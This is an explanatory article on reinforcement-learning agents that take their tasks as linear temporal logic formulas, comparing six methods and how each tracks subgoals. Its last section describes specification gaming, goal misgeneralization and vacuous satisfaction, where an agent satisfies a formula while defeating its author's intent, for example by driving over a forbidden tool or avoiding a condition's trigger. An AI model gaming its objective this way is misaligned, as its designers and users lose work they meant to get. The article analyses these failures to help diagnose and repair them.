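# Specification-conditioned reinforcement-learning agents: satisfying a task formula and following its intended steps

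## What is a specification-conditioned agent?

A specification-conditioned agent is a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that receives its task as a formula and acts to make the formula true. The formula, called the specification, defines which sequences of events count as doing the task. For example, a warehouse robot might receive a formula for fetching a parcel and then a hammer, and later one for fetching a parcel and then a wrench. The aim is a single agent that can satisfy both formulas, and others it did not see in training, without being retrained. The formulas are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

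The first agents trained from LTL, starting around 2014, each learned to satisfy a single formula. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that changing even one item on the robot's list requires retraining such an agent. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network on a newly sampled formula in each episode, then tested it on formulas that were mostly new to it. Other general policies followed, and Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rebuilt six methods in a single code base and compared them in *JAXOLOTL*.

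### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the environment is in some state, such as where a robot stands and what lies around it. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy, here a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards over an episode, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Vaezipoor and colleagues set it to 0.94 in one environment, so a reward ten steps away counts for slightly more than half as much as the same reward now. Discounting therefore favors agents that reach rewards sooner.

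### From states to traces

An LTL formula refers to atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as "the robot is at the parcel", rather than to coordinates or sensor readings. A program called the labeling function takes a state and returns its label, the set of propositions that hold in it. The label is {parcel} when the robot is at the parcel and the empty set, ∅, when it is on bare floor. In the navigation tasks of *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test environments, the function compares the agent's position with the boundaries of certain regions.

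An episode's trace is the sequence of its labels. Whether the episode satisfies the formula depends only on this trace, so two episodes with the same trace get the same verdict, even if their routes differ or the policy chose them for different reasons. Wrong labels can therefore lead to a wrong verdict. According to Jackermeier and colleagues, one limitation of all six methods is that they assume an accurate labeling function with access to state information that the agent may lack.

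LTL adds four operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The meanings in this table follow the short explanations in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misread LTL.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F x, "eventually" | x holds at least once, now or later | F parcel: the robot gets to the parcel at some point |
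| G x, "always" | x holds at every step from now on | G ¬stairs: the robot never goes onto the stairs |
| X x, "next" | x holds at the next step | X door: one step from now the robot is at the door |
| x U y, "until" | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before that | ¬hammer U parcel: the robot gets to the parcel and does not touch the hammer before then |

Two of the four operators would suffice, since F x is shorthand for "true U x" and G x for "¬F¬x". A trace satisfies x U y at step i if y holds at some step j ≥ i and x holds at every step from i up to but not including j. This is stronger than the everyday "until" because it requires y to happen. "Keep the door shut until the courier comes" leaves open whether the courier ever comes, whereas ¬open U courier is false if no courier does.

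Operators can also be nested, and their order can change the task. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives F G green as the formula for reaching a green region and staying there. A robot satisfies G F green instead by returning to green over and over, forever.

LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but episodes end. For many tasks this makes no difference. As Vaezipoor and colleagues note, once the robot has stood on red, "eventually red" is true whatever happens afterwards. One visit to blue makes "never blue" false, but no finite trace is enough to establish that it is true. For G F green, no finite trace can establish either truth or falsity. Benchmarks therefore report a success rate (the share of test episodes whose trace satisfies the formula) for tasks that can finish, and for endless ones they usually count how many times the agent completes the loop.

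### A parcel and then a hammer

Abate and colleagues use the formula F(parcel ∧ F hammer) in one of their experiments. In English it is "eventually fetch the parcel and then the hammer". More literally, it means that parcel holds at some step, and hammer holds at that step or a later one. Here are its truth values on four traces.

- ∅, {parcel}, ∅, {hammer} satisfies it.
- {hammer}, ∅, {parcel}, followed by empty labels forever, does not. The hammer came too early and never came again.
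- {hammer}, {parcel}, {hammer} satisfies it. The second visit to the hammer is enough, and nothing in the formula rules out the first.
- {parcel, hammer} satisfies it in a single step, because "eventually" includes the present.

The last two may surprise someone who had the English sentence in mind.

Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one label at a time and whose state records how much of the task is done. The automaton for F(parcel ∧ F hammer) has three states. It starts in the first, where the whole task remains, and stays there until a label contains parcel. The label {parcel} moves it to the second state, where the remaining task is F hammer. It stays there until a label contains hammer, then moves to the third state, which is accepting and which it never leaves. A label containing both propositions moves it directly from the first state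 to the third. For endless tasks, researchers use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The example also works as a Büchi automaton, since its accepting state loops back to itself.

This automaton has no failure state because, logically, nothing the robot does can make the formula permanently false. The building's layout may still prevent the robot from satisfying it. If the robot drops down a chute to a floor with no hammer, the automaton stays in its second state, just as it would if the hammer were around the corner. The requirement ¬hammer U parcel would add a fourth state, a trap that the automaton enters when the robot touches the hammer before the parcel.

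The agent needs something like an automaton to track its progress because the correct action can depend on what it has already done. Suppose the robot stands at a junction with the parcel to its left and the hammer to its right. Which way it should turn depends on whether it has already been to the parcel, and it can't tell that from its current position. The standard solution is to give the policy both the observation of the environment and some encoding of what remains of the task. The methods differ in what that encoding contains and which component updates it.

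### What training aims at

With these pieces in place the objective is one line. Write φ for a formula, D for a probability distribution over formulas, π|φ for the policy when it receives φ, and τ for an episode that this policy produces. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ], with φ drawn from D and τ from π|φ.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. So the quantity is the probability that the trace satisfies the formula, averaged over the formulas in D. It depends on how common each type of task is in D, so a policy that always fails on a type that makes up one percent of D loses at most one percentage point.

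Reinforcement learning needs rewards, so this probability must be turned into rewards. Vaezipoor and colleagues give +1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes permanently false, and 0 at all other steps. Jackermeier and Abate give 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the automaton. Both methods discount these rewards, so the rewards no longer match the objective exactly. As Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge, the policy that is best under their discounted reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

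In a made-up example, one route to the hammer takes 40 steps and always works, while another takes 10 steps but leads to a dead end half the time. With γ at 0.94 and a single reward of 1 for finishing, the safe route is worth 0.94^40, or about 0.08, and the risky route is worth half of 0.94^10, or about 0.27. The reward-maximizing policy therefore takes the risky route and completes the task half as often as it could. A reward of −1 for failure would not help here, because the dead end never makes the formula false.

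Eventual discounting, a known alternative, discounts only from one accepting visit to the next, not at the steps in between. Jackermeier and Abate decided against it for their main method because it gives a robot that takes a slow route the same return as one that goes directly. They expect their own objective to still produce a high probability of satisfaction in most cases. That seems a reasonable engineering choice, but it means the training reward can be misleading even when the formula is exactly right.

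### Why formulas and not plain English

English is more convenient for telling a robot what to do, and plenty of research uses it, but one argument for formulas is that English is ambiguous. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an instruction that a robot shall visit the kitchen and the office. This may mean visiting both rooms in any order, or visiting the kitchen first. The two meanings have different formulas in LTL, so whoever writes the formula has to choose between them.

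The other advantages are more practical. Once a labeling function exists, a program can check any trace against any formula, so nobody has to judge whether the robot did as told. The same program can also compute rewards. Vaezipoor and colleagues see the main obstacle to training on natural language as the need to assemble, by hand for each environment, a large set of instructions with a reward function for each. Formulas remove this obstacle because a random generator can produce any number of them, and the program can compute the reward for each. One family of tasks in their experiments has more than 5 × 10^39 members. Formulas also combine, and the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. For example, adding ∧ G ¬stairs to any task yields the same task with a ban on the stairs.

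The drawback is that someone has to write the formula. The conference slides for *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) list "difficult to formulate", followed by a question mark, as the only drawback of formal specifications. The difficulty seems real, since Greenman and colleagues found that both students and researchers make mistakes with LTL, most often when they turn an English sentence into a formula.

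### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Two environments from Vaezipoor and colleagues are common in this literature. LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid in which twelve letters each appear on two squares and the remaining 25 squares are blank. The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. The atomic propositions are the letters, and "a" holds when the agent is on a square marked a. The agent observes the whole grid and originally had 75 steps to finish. In the version by Jackermeier and colleagues, the grid wraps around at the edges, and the program discards any layout in which the agent could not reach some square without crossing a letter. Otherwise, a task such as "reach c and avoid everything else on the way" might be impossible for any policy.

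ZoneEnv is the continuous counterpart. A simulated point robot steers and accelerates on a walled floor with eight circular zones, two in each of four colors. A proposition such as "blue" holds while the robot is inside a blue zone. The robot gets its own motion readings and a simulated lidar, but no map. The lidar is a range sensor that gives a signal for each color and direction, and the signal gets stronger as the nearest zone of that color gets closer. Episodes originally ran for up to 1,000 steps. Later versions are harder, with eight colors (Abate and colleagues) or with moving zones and a four-legged robot (Guo and colleagues).

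Both worlds randomize the layout in every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a route. They are also logically simpler than a warehouse because, in their standard versions, letters never share a square and zones never overlap. At most one proposition therefore holds at a time, so a trace like {parcel, hammer} cannot occur.

### Three questions about one episode

When an agent of this kind succeeds, it is tempting to conclude that it did what its author wanted, by following the steps in the formula. That conclusion runs together three separate questions:

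1. Does the trace satisfy the formula?
2. Does the formula capture what its author meant?
3. Do the policy's choices depend on the whole formula?

A success rate answers only the first. A single episode is enough to see how the other two can come out differently.

This example uses the setting in which Abate and colleagues tested F(parcel ∧ F hammer). The robot starts on the left and must choose between two one-way conveyor belts, each leading to a room that the robot cannot leave. Each room contains a parcel. Say that the hammer is in the upper room and a wrench is in the lower one. The task is F(parcel ∧ F hammer) half of the time and F(parcel ∧ F wrench) the other half. Suppose also (this is not in their experiment) that the hammer lies directly between the upper belt and the parcel.

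Given the hammer task, the robot takes the upper belt, runs over the hammer, reaches the parcel, then returns to the hammer. Without the empty labels, the trace is {hammer}, {parcel}, {hammer}. This trace satisfies the formula, so the episode counts as a success.

Suppose the formula's author wanted the robot to leave the hammer alone until it had the parcel. Then the episode went wrong, and the fault is in the formula. Menghi and colleagues give a similar example, F(kitchen ∧ F office), which an expert might write for "the kitchen and then the office" but which still allows the robot to go to the office first. They fix it by adding ¬office U kitchen. The same fix here gives F(parcel ∧ F hammer) ∧ (¬hammer U parcel), which the trace above violates. More training on the original formula would not have taught the agent to avoid the early contact, because that formula doesn't forbid it.

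Suppose instead that the author did not mind the early contact, so the formula is fine. A policy that received the whole formula and chose the upper belt because of the word "hammer" would produce this trace, but so would a policy that always takes the upper belt. Their behavior differs only when the task changes to the wrench. The first policy then takes the lower belt, while the second rides up to a room without a wrench and stays there.

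Some methods produce policies of the second kind by splitting the formula into subgoals and giving the policy only the current one, which in this setting is F parcel for both tasks. Such a policy is myopic because it pursues the current subgoal without regard to later ones. It cannot tell the two tasks apart when it picks a belt, so it cannot succeed in more than 50% of episodes, as Abate and colleagues point out. Vaezipoor and colleagues found the same limit five years earlier, using doors that lock behind the agent instead of belts.

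The 50% comes from the even split between the two tasks. If nine in ten test tasks had asked for the hammer, a policy that always went up could have scored 90%. With both tools in both rooms, it could have scored 100%, and ignoring the last subgoal at the junction would have done no harm on those tasks. The third question is therefore about more than the episodes at hand. It is whether, with the observation held fixed, changing a later part of the formula would change the policy's action wherever a different action is needed. Giving the network the full formula makes this possible but does not guarantee it. Jackermeier and colleagues observed that one method received the whole task and still often failed to plan for its later steps. When a policy has competently learned some other goal that happened to coincide with the intended one in training, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

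## Which part of the system keeps track of the subgoals?

In all the methods covered here, ordinary program code called the tracker keeps track of the subgoals. Once the robot has fetched the parcel, the tracker removes that step from the remaining task. This changes the network's input, so the network needs no memory of the event.

Each time step runs through the same loop:

1. The labeling function computes the label of the current state.
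2. The tracker uses the label to update the remaining formula or the automaton state.
3. A program turns the result into an input for the network.
4. The network chooses an action, and the environment moves on.

The alternative is a network that tracks the subgoals in its own memory. As a baseline, Vaezipoor and colleagues tested a recurrent network that received the original formula throughout the episode and had to keep track of past events itself. On LetterWorld tasks with letters to avoid, drawn from the training distribution, its total reward averaged 0.32, where 1 means success every time and −1 means a violation every time. An agent with a tracker, which used the same type of recurrent network only to read the remaining formula, averaged 0.97. On tasks with nothing to avoid, the gap was smaller, 0.87 against 1.00.

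They also proved that, if the agent observes the full state and the labels are correct, the best policy given only the current state and the tracker's remaining formula achieves the same expected discounted reward as the best policy given the entire history.

### LTL2Action rewrites the formula

The tracker in LTL2Action uses formula progression, a procedure that takes a formula and a label and returns a formula for what remains to be done. A proposition becomes true if it is in the label and false if it is not. "Not" and "and" stay in place while their parts progress, and X φ becomes φ. The rule for "until" does most of the work:

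prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ φ U ψ)

The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is satisfied if either ψ is satisfied starting at this step, or φ holds now and φ U ψ is satisfied starting at the next step. Since F ψ is shorthand for "true U ψ", the rule for "eventually" is prog(F ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ F ψ.

Suppose the task is F(parcel ∧ F hammer) and the label is {parcel}. The inner F hammer progresses to "false ∨ F hammer", which is just F hammer. The whole formula therefore becomes

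(true ∧ F hammer) ∨ F(parcel ∧ F hammer).

This simplifies to F hammer, because any trace that satisfies the right-hand side also satisfies F hammer. With the label ∅ or {hammer}, the proposition "parcel" becomes false and the formula does not change. With {parcel, hammer}, the formula becomes true and the episode ends in success.

The network receives the remaining formula as a parse tree. For F(parcel ∧ F hammer), the tree has five nodes: the outer F, the ∧, parcel, the inner F and hammer. A graph neural network gives each node a vector and updates it in rounds. In each round, it combines a node's vector with those of the nodes directly below, using different weights for a left operand, a right operand and a sole operand. After a fixed number of rounds, the vector at the top represents the whole formula. Hammer is three edges below the top, so information about it takes three rounds to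 reach the top. Once the robot has the parcel, the tree has only two nodes, F and hammer.

So at the junction with the two conveyor belts, the LTL2Action network receives everything it needs to choose the right one. But it has to learn from rewards what the operators mean, including that "parcel" comes before "hammer" in this formula. To make this easier, Vaezipoor and colleagues first train the formula-reading part in a toy world with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true and the aim is to complete formulas in as few actions as possible. Agents with this pretraining learned faster in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv.

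Progression has a drawback for endless tasks. LTL2Action gives a reward only when the formula becomes true or false, but G F green, after simplification, progresses to itself whatever the label. A robot would therefore earn nothing, however often it returned to green.

### GCRL-LTL gives the network one target

In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Qiu, Mao and Zhu train the GCRL-LTL network, which never receives a formula, to reach a single named target, such as a yellow zone. They also train a goal value function, which estimates how well the policy can get from one target to another in a given layout.

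At test time, a program converts the formula's automaton into a graph and weights each edge by the negative logarithm of the estimated value. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the lowest-weight path to an accepting state. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying values, so this path has the highest product of estimated values. For endless tasks, the program also looks for a low-weight loop through the accepting state, and it counts the loop's weight five times when comparing plans.

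In the running example, the plan is parcel, then hammer. The network receives "parcel" until the robot has the parcel, and "hammer" from then on. It has to learn how to reach each target, but it learns nothing about their order and receives no information about later targets. Only the planner uses the later targets, and only to choose between paths.

This can still help a lot. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a series of rooms, and the formula allows eight different paths, some of them blocked or lengthened by obstacles. Each proposition refers to a particular room, so choosing a path through the automaton also means choosing a route through the rooms. In the conveyor-belt building, "parcel" is true at both parcels, so choosing a path through the automaton doesn't determine which belt to take. With separate propositions for the upper and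 lower parcels, the same planner could in principle have picked the right belt. Whether this kind of agent is myopic therefore depends partly on which propositions the formula uses.

The planner in their implementation also runs only once, from the episode's initial state. They mention replanning every few steps as a possible improvement.

### GenZ-LTL adds things to avoid

GenZ-LTL also gives the network only the current subgoal, which consists of one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. In the running example, the first subgoal is "reach parcel, avoid nothing" and the second is "reach hammer, avoid nothing". If the author adds the requirement ¬hammer U parcel, the first subgoal becomes "reach parcel, avoid hammer".

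*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the names of the objects from the network's input where possible. In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL replaces the separate lidar signals for each color with two signals, one for what to reach and one for everything to avoid. If the sensor measures distances, the "avoid" signal gives the distance to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction. In a warehouse with similar sensors, the "reach" signal would point to the nearest parcel before the pickup and to the nearest hammer after it. The network would get no information about which kind of object it was approaching, so anything it had learned about reaching parcels would apply to hammers too.

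This observation reduction keeps the input small. With n propositions there are 2^n possible labels, and without the reduction the network might need a separate reading for each. But the reduction requires the observation to contain separate readings for the different labels, all from essentially the same type of sensor. A single camera image wouldn't divide easily into such readings. Someone also has to write the rule that merges the "avoid" readings.

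Guo and colleagues also treat avoidance differently from the other methods, which usually subtract reward for a violation. Subtracting reward lets a policy trade some risk of violation for faster progress. In GenZ-LTL a function h is positive in unsafe states, and a second value function estimates the worst violation ahead:

V_h(s) = the maximum of h(s_t) over the rest of the episode, starting from s.

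The policy should maximize reward while keeping V_h at or below zero wherever some policy could. Training enforces this constraint approximately, using a state-dependent penalty weight λ(s). If the automaton offers several subgoals, the program picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected discounted reward.

A timeout deals with subgoals that the robot cannot reach. The limit is the longest time the policy needed for a subgoal during training, plus a margin. Suppose the task is F(parcel ∧ F(hammer ∨ wrench)) and the robot is in the lower room, which has only a wrench. If the program picks the hammer first, the timeout eventually makes it switch to the wrench, and the robot succeeds. For F(parcel ∧ F hammer), the program has no other subgoal to switch to, so it reports failure, even though the upper belt would have led to success. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that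 solving subgoals greedily can miss a solution in this way.

### DeepLTL and StructLTL give it a sequence

DeepLTL uses the automaton to list complete plans. From the current automaton state, a search finds every path that leads to an accepting loop. Each step of a path becomes a pair of sets, the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path and the labels that move it somewhere else. Jackermeier and Abate call the result a reach-avoid sequence. If parcels and hammers are never in the same place, the sequence for the running example, apart from the trivial loop at the end, is

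(reach {parcel}, avoid nothing), (reach {hammer}, avoid nothing).

After the pickup only the second pair remains.

To encode a set of labels, the network gives each label a vector, adds the vectors and transforms the sum, so the order of the labels makes no difference. A recurrent network then reads the pairs from last to first, because the first pair matters most for the next action. This recurrent network reads only a list of what the agent still has to do, so it is not a memory of the episode.

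In training, a program generates random reach-avoid sequences and keeps an index of the current step. When the label is in the current reach set, the program raises the index by one. At test time, the automaton state tracks the current step instead. The network has to learn to carry out each step in a way that leaves the later steps possible, but it doesn't have to work out which step is current or learn the temporal operators.

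When several sequences would satisfy the formula, a learned value function scores each one from the current state. The agent follows the highest-scoring sequence until the automaton changes state. The policy therefore receives the whole chosen sequence but none of the alternatives.

The avoid sets also depend partly on learning, because Jackermeier and Abate keep a label in the avoid set only if the value function predicts a large enough loss from it. By the basic definition, the robot should avoid any label that takes the automaton off its current path, even one that finishes the task. For example, if a parcel and a hammer could lie in the same spot, the label {parcel, hammer} would take the automaton directly to its accepting state, skipping the middle state on the path.

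StructLTL follows the same overall plan but describes each step with short Boolean formulas. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give an example with four propositions, a, b, c and d, where the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} all lead to the next state. The network receives the formula a ∧ ¬c instead of the four labels. The researchers hope that an agent that has learned to achieve a and b separately can also achieve a ∧ b.

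A standard algorithm from circuit design finds the shortest such formula, but its input must specify which labels can occur. If parcel and hammer never coincide, the sequence is "parcel", then "hammer". If they can coincide, the first step becomes parcel ∧ ¬hammer, and the single step parcel ∧ hammer is an alternative plan.

The network encodes each formula from the inside out: first propositions, then groups joined by "and", then the groups joined by "or". It combines the steps using attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the content. The current step is compared with every step of the sequence, and step i gets a weight proportional to

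exp(match between step 1 and step i − m(i − 1)).

The network learns the match, while m is a fixed number that favors nearby steps. The network adds the resulting average to its encoding of the current step. Before the pickup, the encoding of "parcel" can therefore differ between the hammer and wrench tasks. After the pickup, the program recomputes the sequence, and "hammer" is the current step. The network has to learn how much the later steps should change the way it pursues the current one.

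### SemLTL describes the current automaton state

Listing every plan can take too much computation. Abate and colleagues tested DeepLTL on one family of LetterWorld tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average, and it did not produce an action within ten minutes. Their own method, SemLTL, constructs automaton states only when the robot reaches them, and it needed about seven states on these tasks.

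It can do this because its automaton states are labelled with LTL formulas. The main formula describes what remains of the task and changes by progression, as in LTL2Action. Endless tasks need a second formula, because the main formula for G F green, for example, never changes. This second formula, called the breakpoint formula, tracks the current round, which here is F green. When it becomes true, the automaton signals an accepting visit and the round starts again.

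A program computes numerical features from these formulas, and the network receives those features instead of the formulas. One feature is based on "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. The program treats each temporal part as an independent yes-or-no variable and computes the share of combinations that make the formula true. For F parcel ∧ F hammer, which requires both items in any order, one of the four combinations makes the formula true, so the trueness is 0.25. After the label {parcel}, the formula becomes F hammer, with trueness 0.5. The feature for {parcel} is the difference, +0.25, a sign that fetching the parcel would be progress.

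Trueness alone would leave the agent myopic, so a second feature covers one step further ahead. For a pair of propositions such as (parcel, hammer), the program progresses the formula as if the robot had just fetched the parcel. It then lists sets of propositions that would satisfy the rest of the task if they held forever, and computes the share of these sets that contain "hammer". For F(parcel ∧ F hammer), that share is 1, while for (parcel, wrench) it is 0. For the wrench task the values are swapped, so the network can distinguish the two tasks at the junction. After the pickup, the trueness feature for {hammer} is +0.5, because fetching the hammer would complete the task.

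The SemLTL network thus gets an incomplete summary of the future and has to learn how to act on it. For example, in a world where only one proposition can hold at a time, a robot might be given the task "parcel, hammer, door" or the task "parcel, door, hammer", each in the given order. If hammer and door held together forever after the parcel, either task would be satisfied, so the feature for pairs has the same values for both. The trueness features and the height of the formula's tree, which SemLTL uses to measure complexity, are also the same. By these definitions, the network gets identical task inputs at the start. It could still complete both tasks in the right order, because the tracker computes new features once the robot has the parcel, and those differ between the tasks.

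*RAD-embeddings* (Yalcinkaya and others, 2024) is a related method. According to Guo and colleagues, it first learns vector encodings for combinations of finite automata and then trains a policy that receives these encodings. The policy gets an encoding of the automaton as a whole, but these automata cannot express tasks that never end.

### What the right order is evidence of

Because the tracker decides which subgoal is current, a system can complete long tasks in the right order even if its network doesn't represent that order. GenZ-LTL is the clearest example. If a programmer changed the tracker to put the hammer before the parcel, the network would fetch them in that order without retraining.

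For some formulas, the right order isn't evidence of skill. With F(parcel ∧ F hammer), a hammer fetched before the parcel doesn't count, so even a robot that moved at random would have fetched the parcel and then the hammer if it ever finished. Adding ¬hammer U parcel changes this, because the robot must then avoid the hammer until it has fetched the parcel. The tracker can pass on this ban and register a violation, but the network controls where the robot goes.

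Methods that show the network later subgoals are harder to interpret. LTL2Action, DeepLTL and StructLTL all give the network enough information to represent the order of the subgoals, and it may well do so. But a network that ignored everything except the current subgoal would often produce the same traces, because the tracker would supply the next subgoal in time, so correctly ordered traces are not enough to establish that the network represents the order.

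In DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL, the network handles one part of the tracking. For F G green, "reach green and stay there", no label marks the moment from which the robot will stay forever. The automaton therefore has a jump that reads no label, and the policy has an extra action that triggers it. Taking this action commits the policy to staying in green from then on, and the tracker checks whether it does.

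This division also makes the network depend on the tracker's input being correct. If the labeling function wrongly reports a parcel, LTL2Action's remaining formula becomes F hammer, and the task encoding no longer shows that the parcel is missing. Vaezipoor and colleagues leave open how an agent should behave when its event detectors are noisy.

### Parts or the whole task

In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier and colleagues call GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL decomposition-based. They call methods that give the policy more of the task's structure holistic.

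The main argument for decomposition is that there are far too many formulas to train on but relatively few subgoals. Qiu and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a sample of formulas isn't guaranteed to handle others. Guo and colleagues add that a policy trained on short sequences of subgoals may do worse on longer ones, whereas a policy that sees one subgoal at a time never encounters a sequence of unfamiliar length.

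The argument for the holistic approach is that the best way to reach one subgoal can depend on the next, as the conveyor belts illustrate. Abate and colleagues concede that holistic learning is harder, because the network has to generalize to new tasks through training alone. Vaezipoor and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect myopic agents to generalize better, but did not find this in their experiments.

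Both arguments seem right to me within their scope. One concerns the risk of an unfamiliar input, and the other concerns the risk of missing information.

Which risk matters more depends on the tasks. If the building has no one-way belts or locking doors, a policy that ignores the next subgoal may lose only some time.

The methods also differ in how much of the future they pass on, even within the holistic group. All six need accurate labels, so the last column lists only further assumptions.

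| Method | Task encoding | What the policy sees of later subgoals | Further assumptions about observations or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Parse tree of the remaining formula | All of them | None |
| GCRL-LTL | One target proposition | Nothing; only the planner uses them | None |
| DeepLTL | Sequence of reach and avoid sets | All steps of one chosen plan | None |
| GenZ-LTL | One label to reach and a set to avoid | Nothing | For the observation reduction: separate, similar sensor readings for each label and a hand-written rule for merging them |
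| SemLTL | Numerical features of the current automaton state | Which propositions matter after a given next one, but not always their order | None |
| StructLTL | Sequence of short Boolean formulas | All steps of one chosen plan, with a bias toward nearby steps | A known list of the labels that can occur |

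## Can an agent satisfy the formula without doing what its author meant?

Yes, an agent can do this even when the tracker and the network both work perfectly. In the conveyor-belt building, the trace {hammer}, {parcel}, {hammer} satisfied the formula, although the author may have wanted the robot to leave the hammer alone until it had the parcel. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated objective in a way its designer did not want. The robot can do this without any cunning, just by taking the shortest route when the hammer lies on it.

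Training makes an agent more likely than chance to satisfy the formula in a way its author didn't intend. If several traces satisfy a formula, the shortest one earns the highest discounted reward. Suppose driving around the hammer adds four steps. At a discount factor of 0.94, the detour lowers the return by about 22%, so the best policy is to drive over the hammer every time.

### Formulas that allow too much

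Two small changes to F(parcel ∧ F hammer) each remove one unwanted trace. The formula ¬hammer U (parcel ∧ F hammer) bans the hammer until the robot is at the parcel, and is equivalent to the repair drawn from Menghi and colleagues' example, F(parcel ∧ F hammer) ∧ (¬hammer U parcel). The formula F(parcel ∧ X F hammer) requires the robot to visit the hammer at least one step after visiting the parcel. The last column of the table shows a stricter formula that also forbids touching the hammer at the moment the robot reaches the parcel. Each trace continues with empty labels forever.

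| Trace | F(parcel ∧ F hammer) | ¬hammer U (parcel ∧ F hammer) | F(parcel ∧ X F hammer) | ¬hammer U (parcel ∧ ¬hammer ∧ F hammer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {parcel}, {hammer} | true | true | true | true |
| {hammer}, {parcel}, {hammer} | true | false | true | false |
| {parcel, hammer} | true | true | false | false |
| {parcel, hammer}, {parcel, hammer} | true | true | true | false |

Adding "until" rules out the early contact, but the robot can still finish in a single step if both objects are in the same place. Adding "next" prevents the robot from finishing in a single step, but it still allows the early contact and helps little when the objects overlap, because the robot only has to stay where it is for one more step.

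The strictest formula is not always the best choice. If the only parcel and the only hammer lie in the same spot, no robot can satisfy it. It also makes early contact with the hammer a permanent failure, whereas under the original formula the robot could still recover. An author who merely prefers that the robot avoid the hammer may not want a formula this strict.

Which of these gaps matters depends on the environment. In the standard LetterWorld, letters never share a square, so the last two traces cannot occur. FlatWorld, another of DeepLTL's test environments, has overlapping colored regions. In the SpecRLBench variants with moving zones, Guo and colleagues let zones overlap temporarily. The formula F(blue ∧ F green) could then become true in a single step if a blue and a green zone both drifted over the robot. So a formula that is adequate for fixed zones can be too weak once the zones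 move.

Another problem is that none of the four formulas in the table requires the robot to pick up the parcel. No temporal operator can fix this, because the proposition "parcel" means only that the robot is at the parcel. A robot that drives to the parcel, leaves it there and drives on to the hammer satisfies all four formulas. To require a pickup, the author needs another proposition, such as "the robot is holding the parcel", and a labeling function that can detect when it is true.

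### Requirements that never come into force

Some requirements are conditional. For example, the formula G(blue → F green) means that whenever the robot is in blue, it must be in green at that step or a later one. A robot that never enters blue satisfies this without ever going to green. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the requirement holds only because its condition never occurs.

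Vacuous satisfaction is usually harmless if the environment controls the condition. A robot that must go to the exit whenever an alarm sounds has done nothing wrong if the alarm never sounds. But if the robot controls the condition, as when it decides whether to enter a blue zone, avoiding the zone may be the easiest way to satisfy the formula.

The same problem occurs in model checking, in which a program checks whether every possible behavior of a system satisfies a formula. Ilan Beer and colleagues worked on detecting vacuous results in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later generalized the approach. The basic test is to replace part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and check again. Replacing F green with "false" in G(blue → F green) gives G ¬blue. If the system satisfies this formula too, the original formula holds whether or not green ever occurs. Someone evaluating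 a reinforcement-learning agent could similarly report how many of its successful traces also satisfy G ¬blue.

This would be useful for some of the formulas on which Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL. One of them, for ZoneEnv, is

((green ∨ blue) → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow.

If the robot enters green or blue on its way to yellow, it must then stay out of yellow until it has been to magenta. But it can also drive straight to yellow without visiting magenta. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of episodes on this formula, LTL2Action in 93% and GCRL-LTL in 89%. LTL2Action did much better here than on the other five ZoneEnv formulas in the same comparison, where it reached at most 69%. DeepLTL needed 106 steps on average, compared with 187 to 303 on the other five.

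These numbers are consistent with policies that usually take the direct route, but success rates and step counts cannot confirm this. The direct route may also be what the formula's author would want. Still, a score of 98% is weak evidence that the agent can carry out the conditional part. A route that avoids the conditional part also doesn't always make a formula easy to satisfy. LTL2Action succeeded in only 44% of episodes on a LetterWorld formula in the same comparison that has such a route.

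Guo and colleagues block the escape route in SpecRLBench's response tasks by requiring the condition to recur. One of these tasks for ZoneEnv is

G F blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

The robot must return to blue over and over, so it can't avoid the obligation to go to green. This works, but it has a side effect. If the robot returns to blue forever and every visit to blue leads to a visit to green, it also returns to green forever. Conversely, if it returns to green forever, every visit to blue has a visit to green after it. The formula is therefore equivalent to

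G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta),

which is one of the benchmark's recurrence tasks. The same holds for the other two ZoneEnv response tasks, each of which has an equivalent among the recurrence tasks.

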